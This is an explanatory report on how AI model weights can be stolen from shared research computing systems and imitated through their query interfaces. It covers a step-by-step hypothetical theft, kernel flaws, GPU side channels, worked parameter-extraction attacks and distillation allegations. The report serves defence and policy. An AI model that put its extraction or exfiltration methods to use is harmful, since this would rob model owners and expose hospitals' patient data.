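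PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports several doubts about the claim. A researcher known as Vx-underground, who archives malware, had never come across FlamingChina. He also asked who would pay to store so much data, putting the price at about $43,000 a month for slow storage and $150,000 for fast storage. According to Yee, the seller was asking only hundreds of thousands of dollars for the full set. That would be a poor return for someone paying commercial storage prices, but an attacker could avoid them by keeping the files on hacked machines. Hofer himself questioned the amount of data. He thought a transfer that large would probably need inside help and that someone would eventually have noticed it.

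Moving ten petabytes in six months would have required about 5 gigabits per second without a pause (8 × 10¹⁶ bits over about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds). A large research centre with a 100-gigabit connection could carry that on 5% of its capacity. Cary suggested that the attacker avoided attention by sending small amounts of data to many destinations, but this wouldn't have reduced the total leaving the centre. Anyone who added up the outgoing traffic could have seen the extra 5 gigabits per second.

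The samples probably came from the centre, or from someone who had taken files from it. The claim of 10 petabytes remains unproven, because even a 10 GB sample would be only a millionth of that. The stories about the samples don't mention model weights.

The exact total matters less to someone protecting a model, because even if the seller exaggerated a thousandfold, the actual 10 terabytes could hold about 70 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model in the usual format. At 5 gigabits per second, copying the student's 14 GB model would take about 22 seconds.

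### Insiders and the Linwei Ding case

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to his personal cloud account, according to trial evidence described in VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own company. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

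In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August, a federal judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade-secret conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In the judge's view, the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and the evidence didn't prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

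The courts have so far confirmed that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he did so for the Chinese state. He is appealing the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned his company, an investment firm and three related entities.

A thief with limited capabilities copied files for about a year inside one of the world's best-defended companies because he already had access. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because stopping an insider takes about as much investment as stopping a gang, even though the insider has far less money and skill.

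Insiders are even harder to spot on a shared research system. It was unusual for a Google employee to move confidential files into a personal account, but a student who copies her project's checkpoints to her university is using the system as intended, and the download would look the same if she planned to sell them. An employer like Google could also check download records against who is about to leave. On a shared system, the resource provider has those records but may not know that the student is leaving, and her university may know but doesn't see what she downloads.

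Administrators at the resource provider need separate consideration because they may be able to read everyone's files, while a project member can usually take only that project's. There are far fewer administrators, though, so it is practical to check and monitor them more closely.

### What officials told Congress about spying

Witnesses at several congressional hearings in 2026 argued that foreign governments want American AI research. The testimony most relevant to the national laboratories came from Jeremy Ison of the Department of Energy, who told a House committee on 15 July that adversaries are targeting the laboratories as well as the universities and companies that the department funds (Ison 2026, *Protecting American Innovation*). He warned that "unclassified does not always mean low risk", particularly in fields that competitors have made national priorities, but he didn't describe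 any theft of a model. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the three nuclear weapons laboratories have withdrawn access from citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, except for three people with waivers.

Six days later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence hadn't kept pace with China's efforts, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's main intelligence service would now be looking at "frontier model companies". Most of that discussion concerned companies, but at a hearing in June, David Shedd, the former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that professors and academic researchers were "all fair targets" too, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI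 secrets* (2026).

These are informed judgements from people who may have seen secret evidence, but their public statements contain few details that others can check. Some of the witnesses were also asking for more money or attention for counterintelligence.

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) argues that China had limited reasons to steal AI models until recently. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April that this was changing because the best models now give an advantage in hacking and some aren't available to outsiders. A foreign government that wants to know what such a model can do has to steal it. This reasoning makes a company's unreleased model at a national laboratory a more likely target, but it hardly applies to the graduate student's model.

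### AI agents and weaker attackers

In RAND's classes, an attacker's staff and budget are a guide to its skill. That guide is less reliable now that an amateur can use AI agents, which can carry out a long series of steps with little supervision, to do some work that used to require a professional.

In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that attackers were experimenting with agents to automate work such as constantly probing a target. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who had linked about twenty AI models, each with its own task, to attack real organisations. The attacker's tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches. In April, Lohn still considered the overall danger "more hypothetical than realized".

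AI can also shorten the time defenders have to repair a known weakness. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Lohn warned that AI speeds up this work. A supercomputer running jobs that last for days is hard to restart, so it may stay exposed for longer than an ordinary server.

An AI agent's persistence matters too, because defenders rely on layers. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose a system has four layers and each stops nine attempts in ten. An attacker who must start again after every failure will need about 10,000 attempts on average. If he can keep his position and retry only the layer that stopped him, he'll need about 40. Lohn worries that an AI agent can do this without tiring. Layers therefore work better when a failed attempt raises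 an alarm and forces the attacker to start again.

Planning only for class 1 is therefore risky for a system connected to the internet, and SL2 is a more realistic minimum. According to Lohn, most major past intrusions came from lapses such as default passwords and missing multifactor authentication, so basic measures should still stop many attacks. It would be sensible to assume that class 2 and 3 attackers have the technical skill of the class above them. Agents are much less useful for the other things that make a state dangerous. They don't give a criminal a trusted employee inside the laboratory or control over one of its suppliers.

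### The lack of confirmed thefts

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of model weights from a shared research system. Even among AI companies, RAND in 2024 counted only one known leak, "and arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online.

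Gladstone AI, a private firm that has worked with the US government, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading AI labs, according to The Washington Times (2025). It based this on interviews with lab staff, intelligence officers, hackers and others. This is an allegation about access to companies, and there is no public confirmation that anyone took weights.

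The lack of public cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because an owner may never notice the copying. RAND found that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts also said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The REDCap group stayed for 26 months, so a theft from a research system that began in late 2024 could easily still be undiscovered.

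How many thefts the absence of public cases can rule out depends on how often thefts become public. If one in ten does, there would be a 35% chance of hearing about none of ten thefts (0.9 to the tenth power) and about a 0.5% chance of hearing about none of fifty. On that assumption, a handful of hidden thefts is quite possible but dozens are unlikely. If only one in a hundred becomes public, there would be a 61% chance of hearing about none of fifty. Nobody knows the true rate, and it is probably lower for state operations than for criminals, who often advertise what they have stolen.

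Another, less worrying explanation is that until recently, few models on research systems were worth stealing, and many of those that were became public anyway. This will be less true if companies place more unreleased models at the national laboratories, so past experience is a poor guide to the risk of their theft.

### Matching attackers to the three models

The graduate student's language model needs SL2, which protects against class 2 attackers. No one would mount a larger operation to steal a model that will be free in two weeks. SL2 also makes it harder to alter the weights before release, which was a more serious risk than theft.

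The medical model needs SL3 because criminals could demand money from the hospital, and a member of staff could look up someone they know. A group like the one behind the REDCap intrusion might also be interested, and SL3 would probably not stop it. Few hospitals could reach SL4, which is another reason to remove names from the notes before training.

The company's unreleased model is valuable enough to justify a class 4 operation. A competitor would have to spend about $300 million to match it at launch, which is 30 times the budget RAND assumes for such an attack. The laboratory should therefore aim for SL4. A full class 5 operation could cost more than the $500 million the company spent on training, so it would be a poor way to save money, but a state might launch one for military reasons. RAND judges that nobody can reliably stop such an operation today. Before it hands over the weights,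 the company has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

All three projects might use the same login nodes. The resource provider can't base the protection of those nodes on the student's model alone, even though most projects resemble hers. An intruder who gets in with her stolen key has also taken the first step towards the other two models. How much further he can go depends on how well the provider separates the projects.

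## How a model's files are reached and copied

Stealing a model's files takes four stages: getting into the system, reaching a checkpoint, gathering the files and moving them out. Each stage should have a safeguard that stops the thief. The login should keep out strangers, and file permissions should keep one project's users out of another's folders. Storage rules should leave few spare copies, and checks at the edge of the network should catch large, unexpected transfers. The intruder with the graduate student's stolen key has passed only the login. A dishonest user starts at the same point because he already has an account.

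### Gaining entry

Using stolen credentials is the simplest way to gain access. Guo and colleagues list the usual attacks on the access zone: guessing passwords, hijacking a user's open session, and intercepting the connection between the user and the machine. Many sites now offer a web portal alongside the command line, and the portal adds the weaknesses of any website.

Researchers expose credentials by leaving them in published code and by sharing accounts. RAND cites a scan of public Python packages that found dozens of administrator keys for Amazon's cloud, which companies and universities had included by accident. It also cites a count that found a password, key or similar secret in 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers upload to GitHub. Some research groups share one account to save time. Anyone who steals its password can then reach everything the group owns on the system, and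 the logs can't show whose laptop the password came from.

Other attacks don't require the attacker to log in. A researcher who installs a package runs somebody else's code with her own permissions. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022 in which attackers published a malicious package under the name of a real component of PyTorch, software that many groups use to train models. The package sent the attackers usernames, system settings and the contents of the user's home folder, which on a supercomputer often holds SSH keys.

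Downloaded models carry the same risk, because some common file formats can run code when a program opens them. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and that others were still appearing a year later. If the student downloaded one to fine-tune, the attacker's code would run inside her job without the attacker having to log in. Smith and Ingram write about AI systems in general, so applying their cases to research supercomputers is an inference, though users there install the same packages.

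An attacker may also get in through a notebook, a web page in which researchers write and run code a piece at a time. Each notebook needs a network port on the machine where it runs. Guo and colleagues warn that other users of a login node may be able to use a port that one user has opened. If the notebook has no password, anyone who reaches it can run code as its owner.

### Reaching the checkpoint

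Once an intruder is inside the system, the file permissions that separate projects still limit which files they can reach. Each file has separate permissions for its owner, a group of users and everybody else. A checkpoint should be readable only by its project. But when a researcher wants to show a file to a colleague in another project and they have no group in common, the quickest solution is to open the folder to everybody, and it is easy to forget to close it again.

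An intruder who can list a folder but can't open its files can probably still tell from their names, sizes and dates which model is the largest and which checkpoint is the latest.

The administrator account, root, can read and change everything on its machine regardless of file permissions. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on all of them. This is because the nodes share storage, and the storage servers often accept whatever user identity a node reports. Someone who controls a node's operating system can therefore claim to be any user.

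The same weakness makes it dangerous to mount the file system (connect it as if it were a local disk) on a machine outside the supercomputer's boundary. A research group might want to do this on a workstation in its own laboratory, where its members may have root. Guo and colleagues say that a rogue machine in this position would have complete control of all the data in the file system. Encrypting the whole file system protects the disks from unauthorised access, but it doesn't keep one user out of another's files.

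An intruder can reach a model's files even more directly through the management zone. Taking over the scheduler, or one of the programs that move files between kinds of storage, may give the intruder every user's rights. The fast connections between compute nodes can also let one node read another's memory without going through the operating system's core, where many security checks take place.

Containers are a weaker barrier than many users assume. In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's software for running containers on graphics processors. An attacker could have used a malicious container to gain root access to the host machine and steal the models of every other customer on it. Wiz warned against relying on containers alone to separate users, SecurityWeek reported. Wiz was writing about commercial clouds, but the warning also applies to research systems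 that use the same software and let users bring their own containers.

### Why one flaw closed clusters across Europe

In early July 2026, computing centres learned of two flaws, Bad Epoll and GhostLock, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most supercomputers. SC Media's *‘Bad Epoll’ vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (2026) reports that Bad Epoll could give an ordinary user root access on kernels from version 6.4 onwards. Anthropic's AI model Mythos had found a related flaw in the same code but missed Bad Epoll, which a researcher later found by hand. OSG's *Linux Kernel rtmutex Local Privilege Escalation (CVE-2026-43499)* (2026) warned American research sites that GhostLock, which was 15 years old, might also have given users root access.

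VUB-HPC (2026), which runs the clusters of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, cut off all logins before any intrusion and reopened its last cluster on 6 July. NHR@FAU (2026), a German centre, followed "many other HPC centers" in closing on 8 July and took more than two days to bring its systems back. Neither centre named the flaws in its notices, but the University of Tartu in Estonia named both flaws when it shut its login nodes for about 18 hours from 9 July (Pingoru, *UTHPC incident*, 2026).

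An attacker needs an account to use a flaw of this kind, so it is a smaller problem on a server that only a few employees can enter. A shared supercomputer may have thousands of accounts, whose users are expected to run their own code. Suppose that on any given day an attacker controls one account in 1,000. A server with 20 accounts then has about a 2% chance of having at least one compromised account, while a supercomputer with 2,000 accounts has an 86% chance. The damage is also greater on the supercomputer, because root may be able to read every project's files. EPFL SCITAS's *Security Update* (2026), a Swiss centre's notice about an earlier flaw called Copy Fail, warned of harm to users' and laboratories' data.

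Closing logins doesn't remove malicious programs already on the system. During the closure, VUB-HPC kept starting queued jobs, while Tartu blocked new jobs but let running ones finish. A malicious job submitted earlier could in principle have used the flaw during that time. VUB-HPC also let users fetch their data through Globus, a file-transfer service. This was probably a smaller risk because a transfer service doesn't have to let users run code, but someone with a stolen login could still have taken that user's files. VUB-HPC found no sign of a breach, and SC Media reported no evidence that attackers were using Bad Epoll widely.

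July's flaws were part of a series. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists several others from the spring and marks one of them, Copy Fail, as used by attackers. UTHPC's *Newly Disclosed Linux kernel Security Incident* reports that Tartu had to interrupt its services again on 23 July because of a flaw affecting a Linux file system. At Hamburg University of Technology, where all the GPU nodes had gone offline, administrators needed a new kernel and an overdue update to the storage software. TUHH (2026) reported all login and compute nodes available on 20 July. Researchers lose time with each closure, so a provider will be tempted to keep the machine open until a patch is ready.

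Someone needs the authority to make that choice. EPFL had no single policy on Copy Fail and left each unit to judge its own risk. EGI, a federation of research computing sites in Europe, was stricter about another kernel flaw in May. *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) gave every EGI site a deadline to patch its machines, apply a workaround or switch off the affected services. Sites that did nothing risked suspension, and the NAIRR Task Force wanted its own coordinating body to have a similar power.

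### What leaks between users of the same hardware

A thief may be able to bypass the file system by reading what an earlier job left in a graphics processor's memory. The processor doesn't clear this memory automatically, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024). How much of a model remains on each processor depends on how the training program divided it. The student's 14 GB of weights fit on one processor, so her whole model could remain there. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 2 TB, or at least 25 processors with 80 GB each, and the thief would need the scheduler to assign him the same processors.

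In the best-known demonstration of leftover data, *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that on many processors from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one user's program could read what another's had left in local memory, a small, fast workspace inside the chip. Nvidia confirmed that its processors weren't affected. On an AMD graphics card running a 7-billion-parameter model, 181 MB leaked per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

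The weights were too large to steal this way. A language model's last step multiplies a large block of weights by a much shorter list of numbers computed from the prompt. That list fitted in local memory, so Sorensen and Khlaaf could take all of it. They then repeated the calculation using weights from a public copy of the same model. Their method can expose what someone asks an open model, but the attacker must already have the weights.

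Later studies have found leaks even where users have separate hardware or separate parts of a chip. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested Nvidia's GH200, which combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor that can be partitioned among several users. The partitions share the counters that track which data the graphics processor uses most. By timing data transfers, a user in one partition could identify the language model running in another with around 90% accuracy and estimate the prompt's length to within about five tokens.

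The same shared parts let two cooperating programs exchange about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, copying the student's model would take five months, and the sending program would already need access to the weights. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a slower channel, at 20 bits per second, between users whose graphics processors share only the server's main memory.

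Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider their finding a security issue because the leaked information was coarse. It also argued that users who don't trust each other don't share its fast link between chips. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need that link. Nvidia is right that the leak reveals very little that would help someone steal weights. However, a thief could still use it to learn that another user is running a model worth pursuing by other means.

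Leaked prompts matter more to a hospital whose staff put patients' notes into a model. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested consumer software for running language models and recovered prompts from 11 of 12 previous users. Moving part of the calculation to a graphics processor didn't prevent this, because the text still passed through the computer's main memory.

Researchers have also recovered weights from hardware, but they needed much deeper access. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an attack that rebuilt a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor, which required physical access to the server. Another attack copied a graphics processor's memory at high speed through altered drivers. Such copies are easy to interpret because the usual software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable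 order.

Jain and colleagues propose a defence of their own and write about companies that rent hardware to run finished models. On a research system, only administrators and intruders with root access can alter drivers. They can usually read the checkpoint from disk, so they would need these methods mainly when a project encrypts its files.

### Gathering the files and moving them out

The weights of a large model usually span many files. A thief needs all of them, plus a small file that describes the architecture. Very little stops the thief at this stage, because an account that can read a file can normally copy it too. The site and the project can only limit how many copies exist and how long they are kept.

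RAND treats extra copies as a separate attack vector. Its examples include checkpoints left over from training and a temporary copy that a researcher forgot. In one case outside AI, a thief stole a laptop onto which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had copied records about 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. The student's download to her university creates a similar risk, because her best checkpoint is then only as safe as the computer she put it on.

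Experiment trackers record the settings and results of every training run, and many also store the checkpoints, so a thief who breaks into one may get both the weights and the settings used to train them. In January 2024, researchers found four critical flaws in MLflow, a popular tracker. Attackers exploited several flaws in Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, to gain access to models and sensitive data. They also used the victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency.

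The last boundary, the edge of the network, is hard to enforce because researchers send large files out every day and a Science DMZ filters them only lightly. Some sites also share their storage over the university's network, which gives files a way out besides the login nodes, data transfer nodes and internet relays.

Owners sometimes copy a model to an outside site themselves. A group that uploads its checkpoints to a private Hugging Face page to share them with colleagues elsewhere relies on that site's settings and on every access token the group has issued. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers with passwords and keys, because a token for the company's cloud storage gave access to more than they had intended. If someone copies a model from an outside site, the supercomputer's logs will show only the owner's legitimate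 upload.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND's 2024 study sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories. RAND wrote it for AI companies, so the right-hand column is a judgement about how far each category applies to a shared research system.

| Category | Vectors | Which ones apply to a shared research system |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Most apply. Users may already run their own code, so the kernel has to contain it |
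| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | All apply, including using one stolen login to obtain others |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws that make a user root apply everywhere; broken encryption and planted backdoors are mainly a concern with states |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | All apply: wrong settings, extra copies and neglected ways of logging in |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flawed or malicious AI software applies; the other three require a model that the attacker can query |
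| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Side channels leak little; crossing an air gap matters at the weapons laboratories |
| Physical access | 7 | Stolen laptops affect everyone; armed break-ins matter only for the most valuable models |
| Supply chain | 3 | All apply, especially through open-source packages |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion and planted staff apply most to administrators |

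RAND found real cases of the vast majority of the vectors, though many came from outside AI. Its experts scored how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. They judged eight of the vectors likely to be infeasible for attackers in classes 1 to 3 but feasible for states. The hospital group, which plans for class 3, can give those eight low priority.

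The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed much more about spies, break-ins and side channels, and most said they were very unsure about the attacks specific to AI. Many thought a full set of weights was too large to leak through a side channel, but RAND points out that a thief could use one to take a much smaller encryption key. The table's judgements about passwords, permissions and software flaws are therefore better supported than the others.

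### One theft from start to finish

In this hypothetical theft, a student's group shares a file system with another group that is training a 70-billion-parameter model. The second group intends to license the model to a company and never release it publicly. The intruder has no connection with either group.

| Stage | What happens | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The student installs a malicious package on her laptop, which sends her SSH key to the intruder | Checking the package first, or protecting the key with a strong passphrase |
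| Entry | He logs in as her | A second proof of identity, or an alert about a login from an unfamiliar place |
| Reaching | He lists the shared file system and finds the neighbours' latest checkpoint | Folders that other projects can't list |
| Reaching | He can open it because one of the neighbours made the folder readable by everybody in May | A rule against such folders, or a regular search for them |
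| Gathering | He copies the 140 GB of weights into the student's storage and leaves the other 840 GB of the checkpoint behind | Encrypted checkpoints, or an alert when an account reads another project's files in bulk |
| Moving out | He downloads the copy through the data transfer node | An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time, or a check on new destinations |

If the neighbours had restricted access to their folder, the intruder would have needed to become root, perhaps through a flaw like Bad Epoll. Patching such flaws promptly might then have stopped him.

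The neighbours lose their model partly because of a package on the student's laptop, which they could not check. The student loses nothing and has little reason to notice. Only the resource provider can see the login, the bulk reading and the download, and each could pass for normal work.

Requiring a second proof of identity at login would probably have been the simplest way to stop this intruder. It wouldn't stop a dishonest user, who could log in with his own account and find the same open folder. If the provider can fix only one of these weaknesses this month, closing folders that everybody can read would protect other users from both intruders and dishonest users.

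## How a model can be imitated through its answers

The intruder in the last example had to log in, find an open folder and download 140 GB. If the model's owners had also let outsiders query it through a web page, a rival could have taken much of its value without access to the files. File permissions and kernel patches don't prevent this, because each answer reveals some information about the model and a service has to give answers to be useful.

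Research groups have good reasons to offer models this way. A hospital might run a risk calculator for other clinics, and NAIRR gives researchers access to models as well as computers. Nearly all the published evidence about imitation comes from commercial services. Applying it to research systems is an inference, but the mathematics is the same wherever the model runs.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reviews attacks on models that users access through queries. It separates exact extraction, which recovers a model's parameters, from functional imitation, which trains another model to behave like the original. In published work, researchers have recovered every parameter of small models but only one layer of a large commercial language model. Anyone who wants a large model's abilities therefore has to imitate it, usually by distillation.

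### Solving for every parameter

The simplest case is logistic regression, a formula that turns several inputs into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It is common in medicine. Suppose a hospital's calculator takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns the probability p that a patient will be readmitted:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The hospital keeps w₁, w₂ and b secret. But the formula can be rearranged:

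ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Anyone who sends a query knows x₁, x₂ and p, so each answer gives one linear equation. Three unknowns require three equations.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ = −0.5 |

A rival now has the whole calculator. The three queries must be independent, which here means the points can't lie on one line. If the third query had been x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, the rival would have confirmed w₁ but learned nothing about w₂.

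Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on models they had trained themselves. Copying a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Their models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used, so a model a hospital trained on ten years of records can be copied in as few queries as one with the same inputs trained on a month of records.

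Rounding the answers helps very little. With two decimal places, the rival in the example would get 1.99, −0.52 and −0.99, which is close enough for most purposes. Returning only "yes" or "no" is a better defence, but Tramèr and colleagues still copied several kinds of model from these answers, using up to 100 times as many queries.

Neural networks have no simple solution of this kind, so the attacker adjusts a copy until its answers match the original's. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs. In another test, Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data. The medical language model had to stay off public websites for a similar reason.

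### One layer of a commercial language model

At five queries per parameter, copying the graduate student's 7-billion-parameter model would take 35 billion queries. The method doesn't work on language models anyway, because they take words as input and have more complicated layers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recover only the last layer.

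A language model's last step turns a short internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. LeftoverLocals also exploited this step. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The last layer, W, is a table of weights with one row per token and one column per number in the list.

Every score is a weighted sum of the same few numbers. If the internal list had only two numbers, the scores for any prompt could be built by adding the scores for two suitable prompts in the right proportions. An attacker can therefore collect lists of scores until each new list can be built from the earlier ones. The number of lists collected before that point is the length of the internal list, called the model's width. On an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave almost exactly that number.

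The attacker can also use the same data to recover the layer's weights, though with their columns mixed together. If Q holds the collected scores, W the weights and H the internal lists that produced the scores, then Q = W × H. The attacker sees only Q, but a standard way of factorising it gives W × G, where G is the unknown square table that mixes the columns.

Commercial services didn't return all the scores, but OpenAI's showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Using both features, a customer could work out the remaining scores.

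| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths. Carlini and colleagues didn't extract the last layer of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data they had taken from the others.

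The last layer of a model the size of LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the weights they had taken. Their result matters mainly because two harmless-looking features exposed weights that the owner believed were secret.

OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, including stopping customers from using both features in the same query, since the attack costs about ten times as much with only one. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), common services now return at most 20 token probabilities. That limit alone wouldn't stop the 2024 attack, which needed only five.

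### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer writes prompts, collects a stronger model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is theft only when someone obtains the answers without permission.

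*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other uses for the stronger model. That model can write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from a training set, or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *JudgeStealer* (2026) covers how this grading ability can be imitated. If a group builds a good grader for scientific work, others could therefore copy it through its answers, as they could a chatbot.

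A useful set of answers can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. If each example ran to 1,000 tokens at four bytes each, the set would take up 43 MB, about 0.3% of the size of the model it trained. An egress limit would therefore do little more to stop the transfer of such a set than to stop the transfer of a stolen training recipe.

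A distilled copy is still worth less than a stolen checkpoint in most respects.

| | Stolen checkpoint | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | All of the original's | Mainly the ones the imitator asked about |
| Work needed before use | Almost none | A base model, processors and more training |
| Safeguards | Present, but the thief can remove them | May be missing from the start |
| Memorised training data | All of it | Only what appeared in the answers |
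| Next version of the model | Requires another theft | Requires more queries |

Reuters found that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced processors. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* also warns that copies may not keep the original's restrictions, and describes military and police uses of Chinese models built partly through distillation.

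### What three US agencies allege

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, and that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI.

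SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies list which American models each company queried and for which skills. They also describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, some sending thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax allegedly redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

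Some of this matches Anthropic's earlier *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in the outcome, but it also has the records of what its customers asked.

The evidence that someone collected answers on this scale is fairly strong, but it is much less certain how much the answers improved Chinese models. CNAS supports strong action against distillation but accepts that nobody can measure its effect directly, because that would mean training the same model twice, with and without the answers. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released both models months before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5's answers can only have gone into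 later versions.

The agencies are also cautious about the Chinese government's role. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. An embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

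Chinese officials had given a more substantial reply in July, when they told American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. According to AsiaOne, they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The officials are right that the technique is standard, and the US agencies accept that it is common in legitimate research. The dispute is about whether developers have permission to distill another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems, and a developer who opens thousands of accounts under false names presumably knows that the provider would object.

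Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, data and model design.

None of these allegations concerns a shared research system, but they are another reason to treat a company's unreleased model at a national laboratory as a likely target.

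### Defences and what they cost researchers

Accounts are easier to verify on a research system than on a commercial service, because the users belong to known projects and universities. A commercial service may have only an email address and a payment card. But strict checks delay students, can exclude collaborators abroad and prevent a group from putting an open demonstration online. They also can't stop a verified user from passing answers on, or an intruder from using a stolen login.

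Verification is harder when researchers reach a commercial model through a cloud company, because the model's owner may not see who is asking. Amazon, for example, promises customers that it won't share their prompts and answers with the companies whose models it hosts.

A service can withhold probabilities from its answers. This blocks the easiest forms of exact extraction, but researchers lose a way to measure how certain a model is. If the service also removes control over token scores, they lose a way to force answers into a fixed format.

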